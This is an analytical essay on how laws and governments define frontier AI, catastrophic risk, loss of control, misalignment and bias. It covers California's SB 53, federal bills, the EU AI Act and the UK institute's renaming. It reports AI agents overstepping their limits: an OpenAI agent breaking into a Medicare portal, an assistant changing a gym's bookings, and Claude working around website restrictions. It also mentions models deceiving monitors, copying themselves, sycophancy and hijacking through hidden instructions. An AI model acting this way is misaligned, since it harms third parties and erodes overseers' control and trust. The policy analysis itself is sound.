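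A legal definition could also use a measure other than compute. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and commit not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Pretraining loss measures how well a model compresses text after only its first stage of training, and lower is better. Unlike a count of operations, it reflects improvements in the efficiency of pretraining. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it, and points out that it does not depend at all on reinforcement learning, the stage at which models learn to write code and solve science problems. A law based on loss alone would ignore that stage, whereas California's definition at least counts the compute used in it.

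Article 51 looks the most durable of these arrangements, because its compute threshold creates only a presumption that a provider can contest. If 10^25 floating-point operations becomes a poor guide to capability, the Commission can raise or lower the threshold or designate individual models. This requires officials who can judge a model's capabilities, whereas the state laws were written to work without them.

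### Which harms count

Once a law covers a model, the developer has to know what to look for. SB 1047 used the term "critical harm", which covered:

- mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- similar harm from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it;
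- other harms to public safety of comparable severity.

SB 53 replaced this with "catastrophic risk", and legislators kept adjusting the figures in the definition. In July 2025, a California State Assembly committee analysis still described these as risks that would cause more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

| Text | Term | Casualties | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | Critical harm | "Mass casualties", no number | $500 million |
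| RAISE Act, original version | Critical harm | 100 killed or seriously injured | $1 billion |
| SB 53, July 2025 | Catastrophic risk | More than 100 killed | $1 billion |
| SB 53, as signed | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| AI Act | Systemic risk | No number | No number |

New York and Illinois have since adopted a definition "virtually identical" to California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The FRONTIER Act also uses the same figures.

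The casualty threshold for "catastrophic risk" fell as SB 53 moved through the legislature, which broadened the definition, but other changes narrowed it. A September 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly lists new exemptions for publicly available information, lawful federal government activity and losses in share value. It also notes that the drafters merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk".

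The duties changed far more than the figures did. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of it. According to the July 2025 analysis, SB 53 "simply requires developers to explain" whether and how they deal with catastrophic risks. A company can satisfy the newer law by describing its own precautions and then keeping to them, so SB 53 is less strict than SB 1047, even though "catastrophic" sounds graver than "critical".

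The definition covers deaths or damage only if they arise from a *single incident*. If a model helped criminals defraud a million people of $2,000 each, the total would be $2 billion, twice the threshold, but it probably wouldn't count because it came from a million separate frauds. A single bank break-in that cost $1.1 billion would count. These laws therefore exclude slow or scattered harms, however large, including many that critics of "frontier AI" worry about.

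The FRONTIER Act adds a standard that the state laws lack. Licensed inspectors would judge whether the biggest developers had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model expected to bring great medical advances could therefore carry more risk of mass death than a less useful one and still pass. The bill doesn't explain how to compare benefits with risk.

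The AI Act defines systemic risk as risk that is specific to high-impact capabilities and has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale, but the definition sets no threshold of deaths or damage. No American definition of catastrophic risk includes fundamental rights. Lawyers dispute what "specific to" means in the EU definition.

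### Misalignment as "loss of control"

These laws mostly cover misalignment under other names. SB 53 describes what a model does rather than what it aims to do. A catastrophic risk can come from a model "evading the control" of its developer or user, or from one that commits a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without "meaningful human oversight", as quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Weapons campaigners spent years trying to get a very similar phrase into a treaty. California adopted its version with little opposition and did not define "meaningful".

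Defining the problem by conduct is practical because an investigator can find out whether a model switched off a monitor or copied itself to another computer. Proving what goal the model was pursuing is much harder, and a company could dispute any answer. But a definition based on conduct largely excludes a misaligned model that has not yet done anything, or has done only something minor.

SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which include a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. A break-in that hurts nobody physically isn't a loss-of-control incident, even if the developer didn't know it was happening. The September 2025 analysis records that legislators had narrowed some categories of incident to those that result in actual harm. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law had not covered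 a hack by an OpenAI system. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, said this was a mistake.

The FRONTIER Act drops the requirement of injury. Its list of critical safety incidents includes "loss of control of such model", as well as a model's use of deception to get around its developer's monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. In August 2026, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing AI systems after an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Events seem to have driven these changes. The California law already contained the phrase "loss of control", and legislators now disputed whether a loss of control had to injure someone before it counted.

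But the bill's list of definitions doesn't include loss of control. If an agent ignored an instruction to stop and kept deleting files for four minutes before an engineer cut its access, one company might report it while another might call it a software bug. The Institute for Security and Technology compares this with a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, where four years later nobody had settled which incidents were serious enough to count.

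European texts mention the cause of a model's conduct as well as the conduct itself. A recital in the AI Act refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The Act's Code of Practice defines loss of control in the usual sense and lists misalignment as one possible source, alongside deception and a model's resistance to changes in its goals. Companies that sign the Code must assess the risk of losing control for every model in the systemic-risk group, even if nothing has gone wrong.

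### Discrimination and the Code of Practice

Discrimination cannot be a catastrophic risk under the American laws. A hiring program that rejects women, for example, does not kill anyone, and its damage does not arise from a single incident. Legislators left such harms to separate laws on the use of AI.

In Europe, people disputed which risks the Code of Practice should cover while independent experts drafted it between late 2024 and July 2025. The second draft included "large-scale, illegal discrimination" among the systemic risks that every signatory must assess. The third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a list of additional risks that companies only had to consider. Assessment remained compulsory only for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

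Digital rights groups objected, and Reporters Without Borders walked out of the drafting process. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act told the Commission that using a code to narrow an agreed law was undemocratic. The Act's text partly supports their objection, since its definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights and the recital that refers to alignment also lists harmful bias and discrimination.

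The case for the narrower list depends on the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities". Small and old models also produce discriminatory outputs, and a risk found in models of every size is hard to call specific to the most advanced ones. Other parts of the Act already deal with hiring software. This is a fair reading of the definition, but it makes the recital's mention of bias rather pointless. One can also answer that a flaw spreads more widely through a model with hundreds of millions of users than through a small model.

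The final Code kept the four compulsory risks. Signatories must also check for others, including risks to fundamental rights, so a company could still conclude that discrimination by its model is a systemic risk. But the company makes that judgment itself and has little reason to reach that conclusion. Fundamental rights are also covered at the reporting stage, because the Act's definition of a "serious incident" includes breaches of EU law that protects them.

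The wording affected which risks companies must address. The Act did not change between the second and third drafts, but the drafters changed how they applied "systemic risk", and addressing discrimination became optional instead of required. Industry pressure may well have prompted the change, but the drafters could defend it by pointing to the phrase "specific to".

### "Imminent" in Anthropic's leaked bill

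In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's controls. The figures match California's, but the reported list of causes is shorter, omitting chemical and nuclear weapons and crimes such as extortion.

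The word "imminent" could matter a great deal. Suppose evaluators find that a model can help a novice make a dangerous virus, but they know of nobody who plans to use it for that. The risk is foreseeable and material, which is enough for SB 53, but a judge might easily decide that it isn't imminent. By the time somebody orders the ingredients, it may be too late to block anything.

The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency authority to suspend or limit a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*. The bill defines that phrase as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Because catastrophic risk in the bill already means a *risk* of disaster, almost any such risk is "present" once the model exists, so the word "imminent" restricts the government very little.

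The procedures differ even more than the definitions. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, points out that under Anthropic's draft the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to block a model. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the independent evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking it. Under these rules, the government would struggle to stop a model even if Congress deleted the word "imminent".

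Anthropic defended the bill by saying it contained sensible policies the company had been advocating since June. Hashim, who otherwise harshly criticises the draft, says its provisions on security, containment failures and automated AI research are better than those in the FRONTIER Act. After the criticism, Anthropic promised to revise the part that would override state laws, which its head of federal affairs called "not precise enough".

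Both federal bills would override state laws on "frontier AI", including those of California, New York and Illinois, so the definition of that term determines what states could no longer regulate as well as what the federal government would. The two areas need not be the same size. According to *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from Trahan's office, the June draft would also have overridden a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. That law applies to models of any size. For developers whose models are trained with well under 10^26 operations, the draft would have removed an existing duty without replacing it with a federal one.

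## "Misalignment" and "bias"

American frontier AI laws cover some misaligned behaviour as "loss of control" and leave discrimination to other statutes. This division works only if officials can distinguish the two problems, which is harder than it seems.

Anyone who alleges misalignment has to know what the system's developers or users intended, because the claim is that the system pursues something else. An investigator can find algorithmic bias without knowing anyone's intentions, by comparing results between groups and applying some standard of fairness. A system can be misaligned, biased, or both.

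### Three faults and what to call them

In 2014 Amazon began building a program to rate job applicants. It learned from ten years of CVs, most of them from men, and it marked down any that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Amazon eventually abandoned it. Nearly everyone calls this bias, but it fits the definition of misalignment just as well. The company wanted good engineers, and the program favored people who resembled earlier applicants, much as the boat-racing agent collected points instead of finishing the race. If an employer wanted to keep women out and built a program that did so, the program would be biased but aligned with its developer's aims.

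When a hiring program rejects qualified women, the name for the problem affects who deals with it. If people call it "misalignment", it goes to machine-learning engineers, who look for a better training objective. No general American law requires an employer's software to be aligned. Statisticians and employment lawyers handle the problem if it is called "bias", and a civil rights agency can ask whether the employer rejected qualified women more often than men. Even if the engineers fixed the program completely, the company would still be liable for the women it had already turned away.

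A chatbot that flatters its users is harder to classify. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model praised and agreed with people too readily. The company had given too much weight to short-term feedback, such as users clicking a thumbs-up. Alignment researchers call this sycophancy and consider it an alignment problem, because training had pushed the model towards winning approval when its makers wanted it to be helpful. A statistician could reasonably call it a bias towards agreement, but it is bias in the legal sense only if the chatbot treats groups differently, for example by correcting men's mistakes and letting women's pass. A discrimination agency has no reason to investigate a chatbot that flatters everyone equally, though a consumer-protection office might.

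The third case involves an agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. In August 2026 ABC News reported that an AI assistant had altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also took another customer off a waiting list and could not put them back. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, cited this as an example of "goal misalignment and unintended behaviour".

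Yet the user got the class. The agent disregarded the gym and the other customer, but the usual definition of misalignment mentions neither. It covers the case only if the user's intentions included obeying the gym's rules, which most people would assume but few would think to state. One displaced customer is not evidence of bias either, though a discrimination lawyer would take an interest if the agent regularly displaced people who booked by telephone and they were mostly elderly. To the gym, the incident was an unauthorised change to a computer system, which is why the advice came from a cyber agency.

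### How researchers came to use separate words

Researchers on bias studied software already in use, and many came from law and the social sciences. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined a program that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had labelled 45% of black people and 23% of white people as higher risk. Its maker replied that a given score predicted reoffending about equally well for both races. Statisticians then showed that when two groups reoffend at different rates, a score generally cannot meet both standards of fairness. The field got its own conference in 2018, and arguments over which standard a court or an employer should meet became one of its main subjects.

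Safety researchers started with machines that did not exist yet, asking how to specify a goal for a system more capable than its makers and how to correct the system if the goal was wrong. Stuart Russell, the textbook author, helped popularise the term "value alignment" for this problem in the mid-2010s. For years the experiments used simple games, and the work had its own donors and institutes. Safety and bias researchers often studied the same failure, in which a program learns a poor substitute for what people want. But bias researchers described whom the failure harmed, while safety researchers described the program's goal, and the two groups seldom needed to read each other's papers.

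People concerned with misalignment and people concerned with bias clashed publicly in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with very large risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) reproduces the letter's questions, including whether to develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", the paper that led to Timnit Gebru's departure from Google.

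Gebru and her co-authors objected within days. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks on synthetic media, but wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, said that the harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". The group wanted rules on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quotes Margaret Mitchell, one of the co-authors, as saying, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

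The letter's most alarming passages attribute the danger to future machines that outsmart and replace people, while the reply attributes it to companies that harm people by using software. Someone who accepts the letter's description will want to limit what laboratories may build, but someone who accepts the reply's will want to inspect how companies use anything they have built, however simple.

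The remedies were compatible, however, and the dispute was mainly over priorities. A pause, which no major laboratory undertook, would not have prevented a transparency law. The letter also asked whether people should automate away all the jobs, a question about employment rather than extinction. Mitchell pointed out that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4", and legislators who wrote compute thresholds soon faced the same difficulty.

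### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

The reply complained that the letter was steering the debate towards imaginary risks. That June, a *Nature* editorial told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, an essay responding to the editorial. The argument has four premises.

1. Public and political attention is limited.
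2. Talk of future catastrophe takes up a large share of it.
3. That share comes out of the attention paid to present harms, and not from other subjects.
4. Harms that lose attention also lose laws, money and enforcement.

If all four claims are true, present harms lose attention. The first is clearly true of a minister's diary or a two-day summit. It is less clearly true of a whole country over several years, because growing interest in AI can increase attention to both kinds of risk.

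Some critics add that talk of extinction speeds up the harm by making AI sound powerful and so attracting investment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions this because ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the alarm. It acknowledges that technology executives who resist regulation and recommend self-regulation could distract people from current harms. But they might do that whether or not anyone talked about extinction.

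Hoes and Gilardi (2025) properly tested the third premise, at least for individuals, in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 9,300 people in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Each treatment group read five news headlines with their opening lines, on AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in style.

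In the first study, respondents then rated only what AI was capable of causing. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, so the second study asked about likelihood and severity separately, and the third asked about capability, likelihood and severity. The table gives the effect of the existential-risk headlines, with p-values adjusted for the number of tests. A low p-value means that chance alone would seldom produce a result that large.

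| Rating | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000) | Study 3 (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm, 1 to 5 | +0.28 (p < 0.01) | Not asked | +0.25 (p = 0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm, 1 to 5 | +0.18 (p < 0.01) | Not asked | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm, 1 to 10 | Not asked | +0.36 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm, 1 to 10 | Not asked | −0.42 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

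Only the −0.42 result supports the crowding-out argument. It is not quite statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level, and it did not recur in the larger third study. The headlines reliably made people take existential risk more seriously, but respondents in every group still thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms. If anything, raising alarm about one risk seems to have slightly raised alarm about the other.

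The experiments can't settle the matter for governments. They measured the effect of reading a few headlines once, not of months of repeated coverage. Respondents could also rate every outcome highly, whereas a legislature with time for one bill has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise AI, concludes that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

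Legislation is better evidence on that point. If the argument were right, states that regulate catastrophic risk would have neglected discrimination, and mostly they haven't. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, lists Illinois's amendments to its Human Rights Act and California's rules on automated decisions alongside those states' frontier laws. Illinois passed its amendments in 2024, well before its frontier law. Colorado passed a broad law against discrimination by AI in May 2024, about a year after the pause letter. It later abandoned most of that law, but it has no frontier law that could have replaced it.

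A legislature can pass both kinds of law because they hardly compete. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, point out that policies on algorithmic discrimination and on cybersecurity concern different systems, actors and trade-offs. Summits, codes and institutes can cover fewer issues. The Bletchley agenda left out ordinary software, the drafters of the EU's code made discrimination an optional risk, and Britain's institute dropped bias from its work when ministers renamed the institute. It seems more plausible in those cases that attention to one risk crowded out another, although industry pressure could also explain the change to the EU's code.

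Some researchers have tried to join the two agendas. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms can make a catastrophe more likely, or harder to deal with, without causing it directly. For instance, a country whose citizens no longer believe anything they read would probably handle a pandemic worse. The pause letter cited this paper too, and Shiri Dori-Hacohen, who co-wrote the paper, also objected. She complains in PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* that other important risks don't get "Hollywood-level attention".

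This gives people who worry about extinction a reason to fund work on disinformation. It does much less for a woman rejected by hiring software, since her case would count only for the very little it adds to the chance of a catastrophe. The paper doesn't estimate the size of any of these effects. A duty to let outsiders test models would probably be a better basis for cooperation, because both communities could use it without agreeing on which harm matters more.

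### "Bias" in Colorado and Washington

Colorado's 2024 law was the first comprehensive AI law in any US state. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, it covered "high-risk" systems, which make or are a substantial factor in consequential decisions in areas such as employment, housing, insurance and health care. Developers and the businesses using their systems had to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", which the law defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact on grounds such as race, sex, age or disability. The definition excluded efforts to widen an applicant pool to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

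The law never took effect. Lowenstein Sandler, another law firm, reports that legislators delayed its start from February to June 2026 amid heavy criticism from industry. In April, Elon Musk's company xAI sued, alleging among other things that "algorithmic discrimination" was unconstitutionally vague, according to CFO Dive. The vagueness complaint was weaker than it sounds, because the word "unlawful" tied the definition to existing discrimination law, although it was unclear how much care was "reasonable". *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May.

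The new law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, regulates "automated decision-making technology" and does not mention algorithmic discrimination. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) confirms that the duty to prevent such discrimination has gone. The privacy group EPIC adds that businesses no longer need risk management programmes or impact assessments, and need not report to the attorney general. They must still tell people when the technology played a part in a consequential decision. After an adverse decision, people can correct wrong data about themselves and sometimes have a human reconsider the decision.

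Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) denies that the legislature gutted the protections. The law now covers financial services and health care organisations, and companies cannot use contracts to shift responsibility for discrimination claims to one another. Goodwin expects some companies to keep doing the old law's assessments to protect themselves. Those with good lawyers may, but the old law required businesses to look for discrimination before it hurt anyone. Under the new law, a rejected applicant learns that software was involved and can check her own data, but neither tells her whether the software rejected women more often than men.

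The change of term probably reflected a decision that legislators had made for other reasons, since they could have found a clearer phrase and kept the duties. They faced a lawsuit, industry opposition and pressure from Washington. Senate majority leader Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, called the first one "pretty aggressive" in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. However, the old term did give xAI something to attack in court.

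In Washington, "bias" had already come to mean something else. President Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, lets agencies buy only large language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The second forbids developers to deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts answers. A vendor can comply by disclosing information such as its system prompt (the standing instructions it gives the model) and its test results. If the government cancels a contract because a vendor broke the rules and didn't fix the problem, the vendor pays to remove the model.

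One of the order's examples is an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders. Google's Gemini had done this in early 2024. Image generators tend to produce mostly white faces, so Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but it had not meant the tuning to apply to historical figures such as Vikings. Gemini's pictures therefore resulted from a failed attempt to correct bias in the older sense, and they were biased in the order's sense. They were also an example of misalignment, because Google had not intended them.

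The two meanings of "bias" can require opposite remedies. Suppose a developer finds that its hiring model rejects women more often than men and adjusts the scores to close the gap. Colorado's first law would probably have counted the adjustment as reasonable care. A December 2025 order against state AI laws singled out that law and suggested it might force models to give false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. On that view, the adjustment itself could be the problem. An earlier order, in April 2025, had told federal agencies to give low priority to cases based only on unequal effects. For now, an American official who promises to remove "bias" from AI could support such adjustments or oppose them.

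### What to call an agent that breaks in

Other terms, mostly plainer ones, have competed with "misalignment" too. Early on 19 June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally was looking up medical spending in Australia. After failing to get one agency's non-public data, it got into a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia and retrieved both public and non-public files. OpenAI had documented the break-in by 12 August but did not tell Services Australia until 10 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

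In its email, OpenAI reported a "security vulnerability" and explained that a model had "identified a way to make the server carry out instructions" without a password. This description was accurate, and it placed the fault in the server. OpenAI sent the email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later and began checking a "potential vulnerability". The prime minister's office heard nine days after OpenAI sent it. Staff might have passed the email on faster if it had begun "our software broke into your computer", but different wording would not have helped them find it sooner.

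Journalists and government officials used stronger words. Coker's (2026) headline, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, presents the event as an ordinary intrusion. White wrote in *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach* that the agent had acted "on its own volition". The prime minister's office used the phrase "rogue AI agent" in a media release, and an official quoted by Grattan (2026) in *When rogue AI agent 'scaled a fence', it reinforced Albanese's case* compared the event to science fiction.

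"Rogue" suggests a machine that has rebelled, but this agent was doing research it had been asked to do. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called the task "benign", according to Bot Mutiny's *UK AI Minister Kanishka Narayan Says an OpenAI Medicare-Style Breach Is Likely* (2026). OpenAI chose to leave out the safeguards that its public models have. Narayan advised laboratories that "if you can't adequately control the risks, do not release the system". But OpenAI had not released this agent, so a rule about releases would not have stopped it.

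Anthropic used a much milder term, "unintended model actions," in the title of its October 2026 report. The report covers Claude's conduct on real websites, where the model mostly worked around restrictions instead of stopping. "Unintended" rules out malice by the company, but not carelessness.

The Australian Signals Directorate's choice of terms is the hardest to predict. It used "goal misalignment" for the gym booking and has published an alert called *Risks of AI misalignment to Australian organisations*. In July, however, it had described OpenAI models' access to the AI platform Hugging Face as "testing" that "demonstrated advanced AI-enabled cyber exploitation techniques" (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). It used more neutral language for the more serious event, perhaps because OpenAI had set those models a hacking test and only the target was unexpected.

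| Name | Used by | Where it puts the fault | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security vulnerability | OpenAI's email | The server | Repair the server |
| Hack | Trade press | Whoever broke in | A criminal investigation |
| Rogue AI agent | Australian government, press | The agent | Contain it or switch it off |
| Unintended model action | Anthropic | Training or test conditions, without blame | Tighter test conditions |
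| Misaligned behaviour | Australian review | What the model learned to pursue | Reporting, testing and retraining |
| Failure to prevent | Australian review | The company | Penalties |

In November the Australian government accepted the 18 recommendations of an official review. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes them. The government is to consider compulsory reporting of AI safety incidents, including "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents", and to explore a criminal offence for a company that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from causing harm. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Crimes usually require a guilty mind, which is hard to prove when software caused the harm and the company says it intended none.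 The proposed offence would instead depend on what the company did beforehand.

Ministers used the word "rogue" but still blamed OpenAI, above all for its silence, though the company will not face criminal penalties for this incident. The prime minister said the company had taken "way too long" to tell them (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). He had been arguing for strict rules before the breach became public, so the word is unlikely to have produced the policy.

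The term "misaligned behaviour" could matter more because it may end up in a statute. The government plans to introduce its AI bill in 2027, and if the bill includes a duty to report such behaviour, somebody will have to define it. Under the usual definition, a company would have to report a hiring program that unintentionally rejects women, like Amazon's, but not one that an employer built to reject them.

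## From "AI safety" to "AI security" in institutes and summits

Many AI failures could go to either safety or security officials. When an AI assistant removed a customer from an Australian gym's waiting list, the official advice came from a cyber intelligence agency, although no hacker was involved. Governments have been renaming the bodies that deal with such failures. In 2025 Britain replaced "safety" with "security" in the name of its AI institute, and the United States dropped "safety" from the name of its own. The international AI summits had already dropped the word from their names.

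### Accidents and adversaries

Engineers usually call protection against accidents "safety" and protection against hostile people "security". The methods differ because hostile people adapt to precautions and accidents don't. If a valve in a chemical plant fails once in 10,000 hours, a safety engineer can add a second valve and calculate how much that helps. A saboteur who can't break both valves will look for something else to break, so a security engineer has to work out what a clever enemy would try next.

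Officials often use "security" in a narrower sense, to mean protecting the state against foreign governments, terrorists and spies. That sense brings in defence ministries and intelligence agencies, with their budgets and secrecy. Some languages hardly distinguish safety from security. Spanish *seguridad*, German *Sicherheit* and Chinese *anquan* can each mean either.

A chatbot that gives a patient the wrong dose by mistake has a safety fault, while a criminal who uses a chatbot to write ransomware is a security problem. Several AI risks fall between the two:

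- Loss of control. A model that deceives its operators or copies itself to another computer behaves like an intruder, but the cause may be a mistake in training. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, treat it as a threat to both national security and society.
- Weak safeguards. Developers train a model to refuse requests for help with weapons, and somebody gets round the refusal. The harm requires an attacker as well as a fault in the product.
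- Hijacked agents. Someone hides instructions in a web page, and an AI agent that reads the page obeys them. The agent's owner did nothing hostile, and neither did the developer.

Algorithmic bias is usually unintentional and involves no adversary, so it hardly ever belongs under "security", but it does belong under "safety" if that word covers all harm to the public.

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which set out the institute's initial remit, states that "both AI safety and security are in scope".

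### Britain changes one word

Peter Kyle, the UK technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, three days after an AI summit in Paris, that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, linked the new name to "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would work with the defence ministry's science laboratory and have a new criminal misuse team working with the Home Office. It would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

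Kyle nevertheless insisted that the institute's work "won't change". Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute and had led the taskforce before it, said the focus had been on security from the start.

Ten days later, Kyle explained the new name to Parliament in a written statement and a letter. In the statement, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) said the name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on", and that its work "doesn't centre on" free speech or on deciding what counts as bias. In the letter, Kyle (2025) told Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, that the change also "brings us into line with public expectations of an organisation like the Institute". He offered no evidence of what the public expected.

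These explanations don't fit together very well, because ministers had nothing to exclude if the institute had never worked on bias, and were changing its work if it had. Kyle told both Parliament and Onwurah that his department dealt with bias elsewhere, through its work on AI assurance and through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports people who develop remedies for discrimination. Only the institute was in a position to test the most advanced models for bias before companies released them, and Kyle did not say that either programme would do so.

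In both texts, Kyle still included a risk that doesn't involve a human adversary. He cited an international report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and warned that dangers might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objected on the day of the announcement. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes him as "deeply concerned" that ministers had explicitly removed bias from the scope of the government's institute. He said the government had promised to tackle a range of harms through that institute, and it was unclear whether it still had any plan to do so. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that neglecting such risks could turn the public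 against AI. A longer version of his statement, published by UKAuthority, also mentions AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment.

Other critics objected for different reasons. The AI Now Institute (2025) saw the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that Britain was turning to the military use of frontier AI, although Kyle's letter describes the laboratory's role as helping to assess what models can do. In the Center for Data Innovation's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025), Ayesha Bhatti complained that the institute still focused on risk. She wanted it to be called the "AI Solutions Institute" and to spread good practice in using AI.

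### What left the remit and what stayed

Kyle's claim that the work wouldn't change can be checked against the institute's documents. The 2023 remit listed four priorities for testing: abilities that could help malicious people, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. In May 2025, three months after the renaming, the institute published *Our Research Agenda*, which has six risk areas.

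| Risk | November 2023 remit | May 2025 agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse | In | In |
| Other crime, such as fraud | Cybercrime only | In, with its own team |
| Loss of control | In | In, as "autonomous systems" |
| Manipulation and persuasion | In | In, as "human influence" |
| Disruption of the labour market, over-reliance on AI | Not among the testing priorities | In, as "societal resilience" |
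| Disinformation | In | Partly, as the mass spread of AI-generated content |
| Privacy harms | In | Not among the six areas |
| Biased outputs and systemic discrimination | In | Out |
| Freedom of speech | Not among the testing priorities | Out |

Bias is the topic most clearly lost in the move from "safety" to "security". It had appeared in a policy paper, and early in 2024 the institute also published findings on biased output from chatbots and image generators, alongside its tests of safeguards. So Kyle was wrong to say that the team's priorities had always matched its new name.

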